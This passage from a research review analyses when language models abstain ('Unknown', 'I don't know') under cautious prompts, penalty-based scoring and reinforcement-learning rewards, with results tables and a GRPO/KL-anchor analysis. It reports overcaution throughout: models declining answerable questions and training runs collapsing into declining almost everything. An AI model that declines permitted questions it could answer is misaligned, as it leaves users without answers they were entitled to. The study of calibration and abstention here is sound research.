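A model that picks "Unknown" may instead be making an ordinary error of logic. In logic datasets such as these, "unknown" can be a correct answer, meaning that the statements neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. FLD and FOLIO both contain questions with that label, although the researchers left them out of the main test. The model may therefore be wrongly claiming that the conclusion can't be proved or disproved, which would explain why the models' explanations attributed the answer to the question. A scoring rule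 that treats "Unknown" as an abstention would not penalize this error.

Other parts of the study support the view that having an extra option matters more than what the option says. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model explained that it would use "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". This shows that models readily use a spare option to abstain, but the explanation also suggests that this model had some doubt.

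The models' written reasoning gives similarly mixed evidence. Abstaining discarded a correct conclusion only slightly more often than it avoided an error. A separate language model judged which conclusion each piece of reasoning supported. When a model had chosen "Unknown", its reasoning supported the correct answer in 40.6% of cases and a wrong label in 37.4%.

### Prompts that urge extreme caution

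Pressure in a prompt can also make a model more cautious. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste tested this in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (April 2026), using questions with images or long documents. They made some existing test questions unanswerable, for example by masking part of a diagram, hiding a page or asking about something that wasn't in the picture. The final set had 1,137 answerable and 942 unanswerable questions.

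The ordinary prompt didn't mention abstaining. The cautious one warned that any mistake could have "extreme negative impacts" and that the user would go to prison for building a poor system, and it told the model to answer only if it was "super confident". The next table shows the effect on two models from 2025. The exam questions are college-level science and engineering problems with images. The shares of answerable questions that the models declined are calculated from the published rates.

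| Model and questions | Prompt | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, exam | ordinary | 68.3% | 1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, exam | cautious | 61.8% | 11% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exam | ordinary | 60.7% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exam | cautious | 59.7% | 5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5, documents | ordinary | 62.9% | 1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5, documents | cautious | 61.2% | 7% | 53.5% |
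| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | ordinary | 67.3% | 2% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | cautious | 64.6% | 9% | 71.2% |

Under the ordinary prompt, both models answered nearly all the unanswerable exam questions. They did so much less often under the cautious prompt, which is more evidence that wording can change a habit formed in training. But the cautious prompt also made them decline other questions they had been answering. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) found a hint of the same effect. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of ten answerable questions when instructed to abstain without enough evidence.

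In the larger study, the warning led GPT-5 to decline about 10 more of every hundred answerable exam questions, and it lost 6.5 right answers. It would therefore probably have got about two-thirds of the newly declined questions right. That matches its accuracy on all the answerable exam questions, so it chose which ones to decline little better than at random. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the other model in the study, declined about 5 more per hundred and lost only 1 right answer. These ratios are uncertain because the test had just 300 answerable exam questions, but they show how the same warning can lead one model to decline mostly questions it would have got wrong and another to decline fairly indiscriminately.

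With a penalty of 1 for each error, the warning lowered GPT-5's score by about 3.4 points per hundred answerable exam questions and raised it by about 32 points per hundred unanswerable ones. The warning would therefore raise the overall score if more than roughly one question in ten were unanswerable. In the test, 46% were. Someone whose questions nearly always have answers would be better off without the warning.

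Madhusudhan and colleagues gave each model a second copy of itself as a checker. The checker could approve an answer or replace it with "I Don't Know", and was instructed that approving a wrong answer was worse than abstaining. With a checker and the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 83% of the unanswerable exam questions but also about half of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on those fell from 60.7% to 38.2%.

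### How one model can do both

GPT-5 declined both too much and too little under the same cautious prompt. It declined 11% of the answerable exam questions, most of which it could probably have got right, and answered 63% of the unanswerable ones, on which any answer was wrong. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, both were mistakes. Changing only its willingness to answer would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other, so it needed to get better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

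Assistants often seem to abstain because of a visible sign of trouble rather than a low chance of being right. Given the cautious prompt and told to reason step by step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of the exam questions that the researchers had rewritten to ask for something impossible or absent from the image. When they left the question unchanged and masked or cropped the image, it declined 26.2%. For questions about documents, it declined 86.4% when evidence was missing, but 37.6% when the evidence was intact and an added note contradicted it. A model that reacts to such signs will miss gaps that aren't obvious, and it may decline answerable questions that look suspicious.

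The effect of an instruction also depends on the task. In another experiment, Madhusudhan and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to consider which evidence was present and which was missing before deciding whether to answer. On the exam questions, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 1.2% to 62.8%, and its accuracy on the answerable ones rose from 60.7% to 64.3%. On the document questions, the same instruction cut its accuracy on the answerable ones from 67.3% to 46.4%.

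Newer models show a similar dependence on the task. The next table gives Ling and colleagues' results for the three lightweight models on 500 logic questions from FLD and 500 medical questions from MedQA. Every question has a right answer other than "Unknown". Responses that were neither right nor declined were wrong.

| Model | Questions | Right without "Unknown" option | Right with it | Wrong with it | Declined with it |
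|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | logic | 78.4% | 53.0% | 4.6% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | medical | 94.2% | 92.6% | 6.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | logic | 61.9% | 23.2% | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | medical | 82.8% | 79.9% | 17.6% | 2.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | logic | 76.5% | 54.1% | 7.3% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | medical | 97.1% | 94.3% | 4.7% | 1.0% |

GPT-5.4-nano declined more than two-thirds of the logic questions but only one in forty of the medical questions, even though it got more than one in six of the medical questions wrong. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the "Unknown" option lowered its net score on the logic questions from about 24 to 16, so it declined too many of them. A penalty of 9 is more plausible for medical advice, and its medical answers would then score about −78 per hundred questions, so it declined too few. Mohamadi and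 colleagues similarly found that the older models they tested never chose "I don't know" on MedQA.

When Ling and colleagues presented the logic questions with lettered options, like the medical ones, the models still chose "Unknown" about as often, so the layout of the choices doesn't explain the contrast. The subject doesn't fully explain it either, because the models declined only 4% to 7% of the questions on LogiQA, a logic test with four ordinary options. Having just two definite answers may make a third option more attractive, or "Unknown" may look like a plausible answer to a true-or-false problem. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

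A single abstention rate is therefore of little use for judging a model unless the task and the prompt are also known. One instruction can change the rate drastically. For example, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess.

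## What happens when models are trained with a reward for abstaining?

Training a model with an abstention reward changes its behaviour far more than describing the reward in a prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried both on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Before training, raising the penalty for wrong answers stated in the prompt from 1 to 5 lowered the share of medical exam questions the model declined from 6.6% to 5.9%. They then trained a separate copy with each penalty. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 declined 46% of the questions, and the copy trained with 5 declined 93%.

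At least four groups have trained copies of the same model with different rewards while keeping the rest of the training the same, or nearly so. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) set the error penalty λ at 1 and varied the abstention reward r for two small open models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did the same for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues set no error penalty and varied the credit their search agents earned for declining. Mohamadi and colleagues, in a method called Reinforced Hesitation, gave abstentions zero points and varied the error penalty.

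The table gives selected values from each set of runs. The third column shows how many questions the model got right in the run that declined least, as a rough measure of how many it could answer. For Wei and colleagues, that run was an extra one that scored abstentions the same as errors.

| Study and model | Questions | Right in the run that declined least | Rewards | Answering thresholds | Share declined |
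|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B | medical exams | 49% | λ = 1; r = −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.3 | 25%, 37.5%, 50%, 65% | 0%, 7%, 78%, 100% |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | medical exams | 61% | λ = 1; r = −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.3 | 25%, 37.5%, 50%, 65% | 0%, 6.5%, 16%, 41% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B, first fine-tuned to abstain | competition mathematics | 25% | λ = 1; r = −0.95, −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 | 2.5%, 25%, 37.5%, 50%, 62.5% | 5%, 44%, 81%, 96%, 98% |
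| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, from scratch | questions needing several searches | 49% | λ = 0; r = 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 2%, 99.9%, 99.9%, 92% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, first taught to search | questions needing several searches | 55% | λ = 0; r = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 1%, 24%, 34%, 42%, 44% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B | logic puzzles | 84% | r = 0; λ = 0, 1, 10, 20 | 0%, 50%, 91%, 95% | about 0%, 20%, 33%, 100% |
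| Mohamadi and colleagues, Qwen3.5 4B | competition mathematics | 88% | r = 0; λ = 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 | 0%, 50%, 67%, 83%, 91% | 0.1%, 6%, 8%, 13%, 34% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B | medical exams | 50% | r = 0; λ = 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 | 0%, 50%, 67%, 83%, 91% | 0%, 46%, 79%, 93%, 99.6% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | factual questions with web pages | 60% | λ = 1; r = −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 25%, 50%, 75% | 15%, 24%, 34% |

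### High abstention rates that fit the rule

At an answering threshold of 50%, the abstention rates in the table range from 6% to 96%. The rule accounts for part of this range, because a model that gets 88% of its questions right should abstain less often than one that gets 25% right.

Comparing a run with the one that declined least gives a rough estimate of how many right answers were lost to declining. Per hundred medical questions, Granite gave 34 fewer right answers and 45 fewer wrong ones with r = 0 than with r = −0.5. If both copies had the same knowledge, Granite would have answered about 43% of the newly declined questions correctly, which is below the 50% threshold. Declining 78% of the questions raised Granite's net score from about −2 to 9, but users lost 34 of the 49 right answers they would otherwise have received.

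Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so a measured rate near 50% could easily be off by ten percentage points. The test is too small to settle whether Qwen3-4B declined too much when trained with r = 0. Compared with the copy trained with r = −0.5, the r = 0 copy seems to have given up answers that were right 28% of the time, which makes its abstentions look sensible. Compared with the untrained model, which was more accurate than any of the trained copies, the figure is 68%, which makes them look needless.

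Mohamadi and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 2,538 mathematics problems. They took the problems that each penalised copy declined at least half the time and tested how well the copy trained without a penalty did on them. The unpenalised copy got 34% right on the problems declined by the copy with a penalty of 1, compared with 88% overall. The penalised copy had therefore learned to pick out problems on which answers were likely to be wrong.

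With a penalty of 10, the model declined many more problems, and the unpenalised copy got 75% of those right. That is below the 91% threshold, so the abstentions as a group made sense under the scoring rule. Raising the training penalty from 5 to 10 removed about 19 right answers and 2.5 wrong ones per hundred. This raises the score if each error loses 10 points, since avoiding 2.5 errors saves 25 points and the lost right answers were worth about 19, but it lowers the score if each error loses only 5.

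Training a single model for all these penalties worked less well. Mohamadi and colleagues drew a penalty at random for each training example and stated it in the prompt. When the stated penalty increased from 0 to 10, the model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. The model behaved much like one trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average penalty in its training.

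### When a model declines nearly everything

Several runs ended with the model declining almost every question. On the medical questions, this was the right policy for Qwen3-1.7B under a penalty of 10. With that penalty, answering improves the expected score only if the model is right more than 91% of the time, and no copy of the model was right more than 87% of the time on the few questions it chose to answer. The copy trained with a penalty of 5 would have scored about −3 per hundred questions under a penalty of 10, which is worse than declining everything.

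Granite's 100% abstention rate with r = 0.3 is harder to judge. Declining everything earns 30 points per hundred questions. The copy trained with r = 0 would have earned about 32 under the same rule, because it got 15 questions right and only 6 wrong. With so few attempts, the two-point difference could be due to chance.

On the logic puzzles, the model clearly declined too much. Each puzzle describes an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. Trained with a penalty of 20, Qwen3-1.7B declined every puzzle and scored 0. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 scored about 56 per hundred puzzles when Mohamadi and colleagues graded it with the penalty of 20. The model could therefore have learned a far better policy for the penalty of 20, but training with that penalty did not produce one.

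The search agents trained from scratch did even worse by the standard of their reward rule. With r = 0.05, answering scores better on average than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 5%. Answering everything would have earned about 49 points per hundred questions, but the agent declined 99.9% of them and earned 5. With r = 0.2, the agent attempted about 8% of the questions and got almost none right. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to declining being much easier than searching, so an agent can earn reward by declining before it has learned to search.

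The lowest positive threshold in the search experiments produced one of the most complete collapses into abstention. A high penalty for wrong answers can make frequent abstention correct, but models can also collapse without one.

### How the starting point changes the result

Zhang and colleagues also trained agents that already knew how to search. They had first fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. The fine-tuned agent got 53% of the test questions right and never declined. Reinforcement learning with r = 0.2 then raised its abstention rate to 24%, whereas the agent trained from scratch with the same credit reached 92%.

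Even the agents that had learned to search didn't follow the threshold exactly. With r = 0.2, answering was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above 20%, but the agent declined questions it would have got right about 28% of the time, judging by the run without a credit. It declined slightly too often and lost about two points per hundred questions as a result. With r = 0.8, the agent declined too little. It answered 56% of the questions and got 75% of those right, but abstaining earned more than an answer with a 75% chance of being right. Declining every question would have earned 80 points per hundred, compared with the 78 it earned.

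Another experiment in the same study also suggests that an agent's starting point affects how often it declines questions. Zhang and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable instead of rewarding abstention. The agent trained from scratch then declined 52% of the test questions, while the one that already knew how to search declined 2%.

Jha and colleagues varied Granite's starting point on the medical questions by fine-tuning it before reinforcement learning. For one version, they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers in the fine-tuning data with "I don't know". For another, they used R-Tuning, which replaces answers with "I don't know" only for questions the original model got wrong. Both versions then had the same reinforcement learning with r = 0. The version with random labels declined 73% of the test questions, close to the 78% that Granite declined without any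 fine-tuning. The R-Tuning version declined 7%.

The results don't show clearly whether the version with random labels learned which questions to decline. When r rose from −0.5 to −0.25, the share of questions it declined rose from 3% to 21%. It still got 39% of all questions right, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 40% to 49%. At r = −0.1 it declined 42%, and its accuracy on attempted questions was only about 34%. At r = 0 that accuracy was 48%. The test had only about 100 questions, so much of this variation could be chance.

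With the R-Tuning version, changing the reward from r = −0.5 to 0.1 had almost no effect on the medical questions, where the abstention rate stayed between 4% and 8%. On the mathematics problems, the rate after R-Tuning climbed from 5% to 98%, as the table shows. Jha and colleagues suggest that the model could not recover because R-Tuning had made about 60% of the training data abstentions. This explanation fits the mathematics results better than the medical ones, where the model kept answering and got 46% to 48% of the questions right.

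On mathematics, the fine-tuning apparently reduced accuracy more than the abstention reward did. The original Granite got about 50% of the problems right. After R-Tuning and reinforcement learning with r = −0.95, which penalizes an abstention almost as much as an error, it declined only 5% but got only 25% right. With r = 0, a model should answer only when it is at least 50% likely to be right, so a model this weak should decline most problems. Its 96% abstention rate at that setting therefore reflects its earlier loss of ability more than the reward.

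Without the fine-tuning, Granite didn't learn to abstain on mathematics. It initially said "I don't know" in about 0.03% of its responses, even though the prompt invited it to. GRPO can only reinforce responses the model produces, so it had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with r = −0.25, Granite declined none of the problems and got 66% right. Jha and colleagues describe this as a failure of exploration, but at a threshold of 37.5%, a model that is right two-thirds of the time has good reason to answer most problems anyway.

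### A collapse that reversed

A model can also decline too many questions early in training and recover later. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained on the logic puzzles with a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier two-thirds of the puzzles reached 97% around step 80. By step 300 of 312, it had dropped to about 10%, while the model still declined more than 95% of the hard puzzles. They see the recovery as evidence that the model was learning which puzzles to attempt and had not lost its ability to solve them. If they had stopped training at step 80, this run would have looked much like the one with a penalty of 20, which never recovered.

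The limit on response length may have contributed to the early peak. At the start of training, about 90% of the model's responses to hard puzzles and 25% of those to easy ones exceeded the limit of 4,096 tokens. A cut-off response counted as wrong and also incurred a formatting penalty, for a total loss of 15 points when λ was 10. "I don't know" was short and incurred no penalty. In a sample of 44 abstentions from the trained models, 59% referred to time or effort, such as "This is taking too long". Some of these abstentions may therefore reflect the length limit more than doubt about the answer.

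One caption in the paper gives wrong-answer rates of 10% to 15% for penalties of 10 and above, while the main text gives a rate below 1% for a penalty of 10. The main text's figure is more plausible. When wrong answers are scored with a penalty of 20, a model that got even 10% of the puzzles wrong could score at most −110 per hundred puzzles, but the copy trained with a penalty of 10 scored about 56.

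After the recovery, some needless abstentions remained. Mohamadi and colleagues list five puzzles on which the copy trained with a penalty of 10 was especially cautious. The copy trained without a penalty solved two of them every time and a third 98% of the time, but the cautious copy declined these three in 69% to 78% of its attempts. If both copies had the same ability, these are over-abstentions, because the success rates are above the 91% threshold for answering. The cautious copy always declined the other two puzzles, but there it was following the rule, because the unpenalised copy solved them 86% and 88% of the time, which is below the threshold.

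Repeating the declined puzzles gives another estimate of how many the model could have solved. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 initially got 77.5% of all puzzles right and declined 19.5%. Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each declined puzzle until the model answered, up to a total of 64 attempts. It then got 92.5% right and declined 0.5%. Of every 100 puzzles, 19 received a new answer, and about 15 of those answers (79%) were right, well above the 50% threshold.

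Unlike in a forced-answer test, the model could keep declining until one of its attempts led to an answer it was willing to give, so a single forced attempt might have done worse. Still, many of the original abstentions came from an unlucky line of reasoning on a puzzle the model could solve.

### Rewards that produced moderate abstention

Wei and colleagues show that training with a ternary reward doesn't have to end in collapse. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages, and used a larger language model to grade the answers. The next table shows the outcome for each abstention reward, with the error penalty fixed at 1. The shares of right answers are calculated from the published scores. In the last row, an abstention was penalized as much as an error.

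| Abstention reward r | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |
| −1 (same as an error) | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |

Compared with the last row, the model trained with r = 0 gave about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, so it would have got only about 16% of the newly declined questions right. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 removed another 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones. The model would have got about 63% of these questions right, which is below the 75% threshold for r = 0.5, so declining them still made sense under its training reward. But a user who loses one point for an error and nothing for an abstention would have been better off with the answers.

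Wei and colleagues conclude that r = 0 gives the best balance, but this partly reflects how they score the models. They rank them by net score with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which is the same reward the r = 0 model was trained on. If the test gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with r = 0.5 would beat the r = 0 model by 51.6 to 49.2. If the test deducted half a point for each abstention, the r = 0 model would still beat the model trained with r = −0.5, by 25.2 to 23.1.

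During training, the abstention rate rose on questions where none of the model's sampled responses was right and fell on questions where at least one was, as GRPO is meant to make it do. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the trained model declined 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong.

Yet with the same ternary reward, the model almost stopped answering when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked the answers with a simple rule-based program. Judging by the published scores, it declined about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. Wei and colleagues explain that the language model could recognise partly correct answers and subtler errors. If a program rejects correct answers because of their wording, answering earns less reward than it should, even though the reward values for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions have not changed.

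### Which differences are confounded

Separate studies trained Granite and Qwen3-1.7B on the same medical question set, MedMCQA, with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and no credit for abstaining. Granite declined 78% of the questions and Qwen3-1.7B declined 46%, although their accuracy was similar, about 50%, in the runs that declined least. Granite's test was small, but that cannot explain a gap of 32 percentage points.

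Several other differences might explain it. Jha and colleagues told the model to answer only if it was certain, while Mohamadi and colleagues stated the scoring rule. Jha and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high, so each update could change the model more, and trained for up to 500 steps instead of 150. They also adjusted a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. Qwen3-1.7B had also had a short warm-up that rewarded correct answers before the penalty applied. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

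Jha and colleagues suggest that larger models cope better with abstention rewards, because Qwen3-4B kept answering where Granite stopped. But Qwen3-4B was also more accurate from the start and came from a different developer. Wei and colleagues tested more sizes with r = 0. The abstention rates on CRAG, calculated from their scores, were 46%, 32% and 24% for Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Here too, the larger models were more accurate before training (45%, 49% and 56%, in the same order). A 3-billion-parameter Llama model declined about 30% of questions, so a small model doesn't necessarily stop answering.

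A model's accuracy can greatly affect how often it declines, even when its size stays the same. When Wei and colleagues trained and tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without the web pages, it answered 25% of the CRAG questions correctly instead of 50%, and declined 66% instead of 32%. Declining more was appropriate because the model had less information.

The effect of initialisation is easier to isolate because Zhang and colleagues, and Jha and colleagues, each changed it while keeping the model and reward the same. But teaching an agent to search both makes it more likely to find the answer and gives it the habit of always answering, since none of the example searches ended in a refusal. The experiment doesn't show how much each change helped prevent the collapse.

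The penalties are also hard to compare across studies. Zhang and colleagues rewarded citing the right documents as well as the final answer, and gave more weight to covering the necessary evidence than to the answer. The thresholds in the table describe only the reward for the answer. In the puzzle experiments, the penalty for a badly formatted or unfinished response rose along with the penalty for an error, so a higher λ also made long attempts riskier.

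Choosing when to stop training can make a reward look safer than it is. For each penalty on the mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues reported the version of the model with the highest reward on the validation problems, up to step 150. For the model with a penalty of 10, whose abstention rate had fluctuated the most during training, they chose step 110. Its 34% abstention rate therefore reflects the choice of stopping point as well as the training. A developer who used the same reward but trained for a fixed number of steps might have ended up with a model that abstained much more often.

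The use of a KL anchor doesn't separate the successful runs from the failures either. Che and colleagues saw models with one stop answering, but Wei and colleagues used one with a weight of 0.001 and got moderate abstention. The search agents that collapsed had no KL anchor, and neither did the model that stopped solving logic puzzles under a penalty of 20.

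## Why can training overshoot the threshold that the rule sets?

An ideal model would abstain only when its chance of being right was below the answering threshold. But some trained models abstain on every question, even where answering would clearly score higher, as Qwen3-1.7B did on the logic puzzles under a penalty of 20.

The threshold formula assumes that the model's chance of being right is known and fixed, and it applies to each question separately. In training, however, updates depend on a few sampled responses, an update from one question changes the replies to others, and a model gets better at answering only by attempting answers. These differences can make the model abstain more than the scoring rule calls for.

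### Groups without a correct answer

Suppose a GRPO group of eight contains six wrong answers, which score −1 each, and two abstentions, which score 0. The average reward is −0.75, so each abstention is 0.75 above average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below. Standard GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.43, which gives each abstention a rating of 1.73. The next table shows the same calculation for this group under two other rules.

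| Error penalty λ | Abstention reward r | Average reward | Abstention minus average | Standard deviation | Final rating of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 1.73 |
| 9 | 0 | −6.75 | 6.75 | 3.897 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | 0.0217 | 1.73 |

When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, any abstention reward above the score for an error favours abstaining. The size of the difference doesn't matter, because dividing by the spread of the group's rewards scales small and large differences to the same final rating.

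In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that such groups set off a collapse they call the abstention trap. They sampled groups of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to factual questions from NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, then sorted the groups by the kinds of response they contained. They left out groups from which a model would learn nothing about abstaining, such as those with no abstentions. Most of the remaining groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions.

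In one set of training runs on NaturalQuestions, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell early on. The effect was strongest with the smallest batch size tested, 64, where the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. Batch size can't be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues also used a batch size of 64 and got moderate abstention.

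Gao and colleagues describe the trap as irreversible, but their main runs with this reward didn't end in total abstention. The share of questions declined rose from 6.0% to 53.6% for Llama and from 32.5% to 83.0% for Qwen. With a penalty of 1, their net scores rose to about 23 and 7 per hundred questions, from −17 and −22 before training. A model that declines everything scores 0, so the small-batch run overshot, but the main runs improved under their own reward.

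With a penalty of 1, groups like these don't distort the threshold on any single question, but the mix of questions can. Right and wrong answers earn equal and opposite rewards, so if the model is right 60% of the time on a question, training on average pushes it towards answering. But in a group with four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention gets a rating of only −0.30. It takes nearly six such groups to offset one group with six wrong answers and two abstentions. If the model decides whether to answer using much the same parameters for all questions, a training set full of questions it gets wrong can push it to abstain on the others too.

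With a small abstention reward, the division distorts the threshold. Suppose wrong answers carry no penalty and an abstention scores 0.05, so the model should answer whenever it is more than 5% likely to be right. On a question with a 10% chance, six attempts to answer will all be wrong 53% of the time, and each abstention in the group then gets a rating of 1.73. If one attempt is right, each abstention gets −0.27. The average rating over all possible outcomes is about 0.77, so training favours abstention on a question that the model should answer. Without the division, the average would be about −0.04, which correctly favours answering.

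In groups with six attempts and two abstentions, the division raises the break-even point from 5% to about 23%. If the search agents trained from scratch were trained with this division, it might help explain why they collapsed at a threshold of only 5%, but their reward also had other parts, which would change the calculation.

### Questions the model stops attempting

A model can learn to answer a question better only if it sometimes tries. If it learns to decline before it learns to answer well, as the search agents trained from scratch did, right answers may become too rare for training to reinforce.

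Che and colleagues calculate that if a model answers a question only once in a thousand responses, 99.2% of groups of eight responses will contain only abstentions and so produce no update. Even with groups of 256, the figure is 77.4%.

Some training systems discard groups of responses that all earn the same reward and sample new groups until they find one with mixed rewards. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't solve the problem. In the example above, the system would need about 125 times as many responses for each update, and the average push per response would stay the same. If that push favours abstention, the model still collapses into abstaining, and resampling only changes how many responses each update uses.

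Abstaining early in training can also prevent gains in accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained the same models with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Llama answered 38.7% of NaturalQuestions correctly before this training and 56.3% after it. It had declined only 6.0% of the questions before training, so at least 11.6 of the 17.6 percentage points gained came from questions it had first answered wrongly. With the reward of 1, 0 and −1, its share of right answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%.

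Declining a question may therefore be a mistake for a model that would soon learn to answer it, even if it may be the best choice for a model whose abilities are fixed. A simulation by Che and colleagues shows how little a model may learn once it mostly abstains. Average accuracy had to rise by 27 percentage points to remove the pressure towards abstention, but accuracy had risen by only half a point by the time the average reward returned to zero.

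The same thing can happen to abstention. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues first rewarded only right answers, then switched to a reward that favoured abstaining on questions the model couldn't answer. By then the model never said "I don't know", so training had no abstentions to reinforce. The model ended up answering every question and getting 44.5% of them wrong. The original Granite model had a similar problem on mathematics.

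### One decision shared by many questions

Che and colleagues offer a theory of how a model can stop answering questions that it already gets right almost every time. In the class of models they analyse, this collapse happens only when three conditions all hold. The model's average chance of being right across the training questions must be below the threshold, so that answering everything loses points. The questions must share the part of the model that decides whether to answer. And abstaining must be a distinct action that the model either takes or doesn't.

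In their main experiment, the penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5 points, so the answering threshold was about 82%. Four-fifths of the training questions were hard, and the model got these right roughly 15% to 35% of the time. The rest were easy, and it got these right at least 90% of the time. If the typical accuracies are 25% and 95%, answering a hard question loses about 3.1 points on average and answering an easy one gains about 0.7. Answering everything would lose about 2.4 points per question. An ideal test-taker would answer only the easy questions and earn about 0.15 points per question, averaged over all questions.

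If the model had a separate setting for its willingness to answer each question, training would lower the setting for hard questions and raise it for easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that such a model ends up close to the ideal rule when the KL anchor is weak. If the questions share one setting, each easy question raises it a little while four hard ones lower it a lot, so the model becomes less willing to answer easy and hard questions alike.

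The model could avoid this by learning to tell the two kinds of question apart. In the theory it eventually does, but this learning also depends on answering, so it slows down as answers become rare. The theory assumes that the model decides whether to answer using a signal with a limited range, such as a confidence score between 0 and 1, which slows recovery further. If the signal has no such limits, the model can recover much sooner.

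In a simulation with equal numbers of questions that the model got right 90% and 20% of the time, average accuracy was 55%. With a penalty of 1, the threshold was 50% and the model did not collapse into declining every question. With a penalty of 4.5, the trained model answered no questions, however good its signal was. With the best signal tested, an ideal test-taker would have answered 46.9% of the questions.

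### Why the KL anchor doesn't stop the fall

Che and colleagues show that the KL term, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting behaviour, constrains the model less as it stops answering.

They write the probability that the model answers as

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

Here v is an adjustable number inside the model that controls its willingness to answer. At v = 0 the model answers half the time, at v = 2 about 88% of the time, and at v = −5 less than 1% of the time. Their central identity gives the rate at which the KL divergence changes as v changes:

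d/dv KL(σ(v) ‖ σ(v₀)) = σ′(v)(v − v₀).

The left-hand side compares two yes-or-no choices about answering, one made with the current probability σ(v) and the other with the original probability σ(v₀). Here v₀ is the value of v before training, so v − v₀ is how far the model has moved. The factor σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is the slope of σ(v), the rate at which the probability of answering changes with v. When the model almost never answers, σ(v) is close to zero, and so is the slope.

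The reward has the same factor. If an answer to a question has probability p of being right, its average score is (1 + λ)p − λ, and the model earns that score only when it answers. With an anchor of weight β, the total push on v is therefore

σ′(v)[(1 + λ)p − λ − β(v − v₀)].

As σ′(v) shrinks, the push from the reward and the pull from the anchor shrink together. The next table shows both for a model that starts at v = 2, with an anchor weight of 0.01, on questions where answering loses half a point on average.

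| v | Answer probability | Push towards abstaining from the reward | Pull towards answering from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.052 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.0033 | 0.0005 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |

The anchor grows stronger relative to the reward as v falls, but far too slowly. The two balance only when v has fallen by 50, to −48, and by then the chance of an answer is too small to matter. A later change that favoured answering again, such as a better signal for recognising easy questions, would have little effect at first because the same small factor would multiply it.

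The total anchor penalty for abstaining on every question is also small. For a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, complete abstention has a KL divergence of about 2.1. With an anchor weight of 0.05, near the top of the usual range, the penalty is about 0.11 points. Answering 88% of the questions in the table would lose 0.44 points on average. Che and colleagues estimate that in a model calibrated to public test results, the anchor weight would need to be about 0.12 to make complete abstention less attractive than the starting behaviour. For a model that initially answers 99.9% of questions, the required weight is about 0.04.

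For full written responses, the anchor can even favour abstention. If training has changed the wording of the model's answers, the anchor penalises that change only when the model answers. A stock "I don't know" that hasn't changed incurs no extra penalty.

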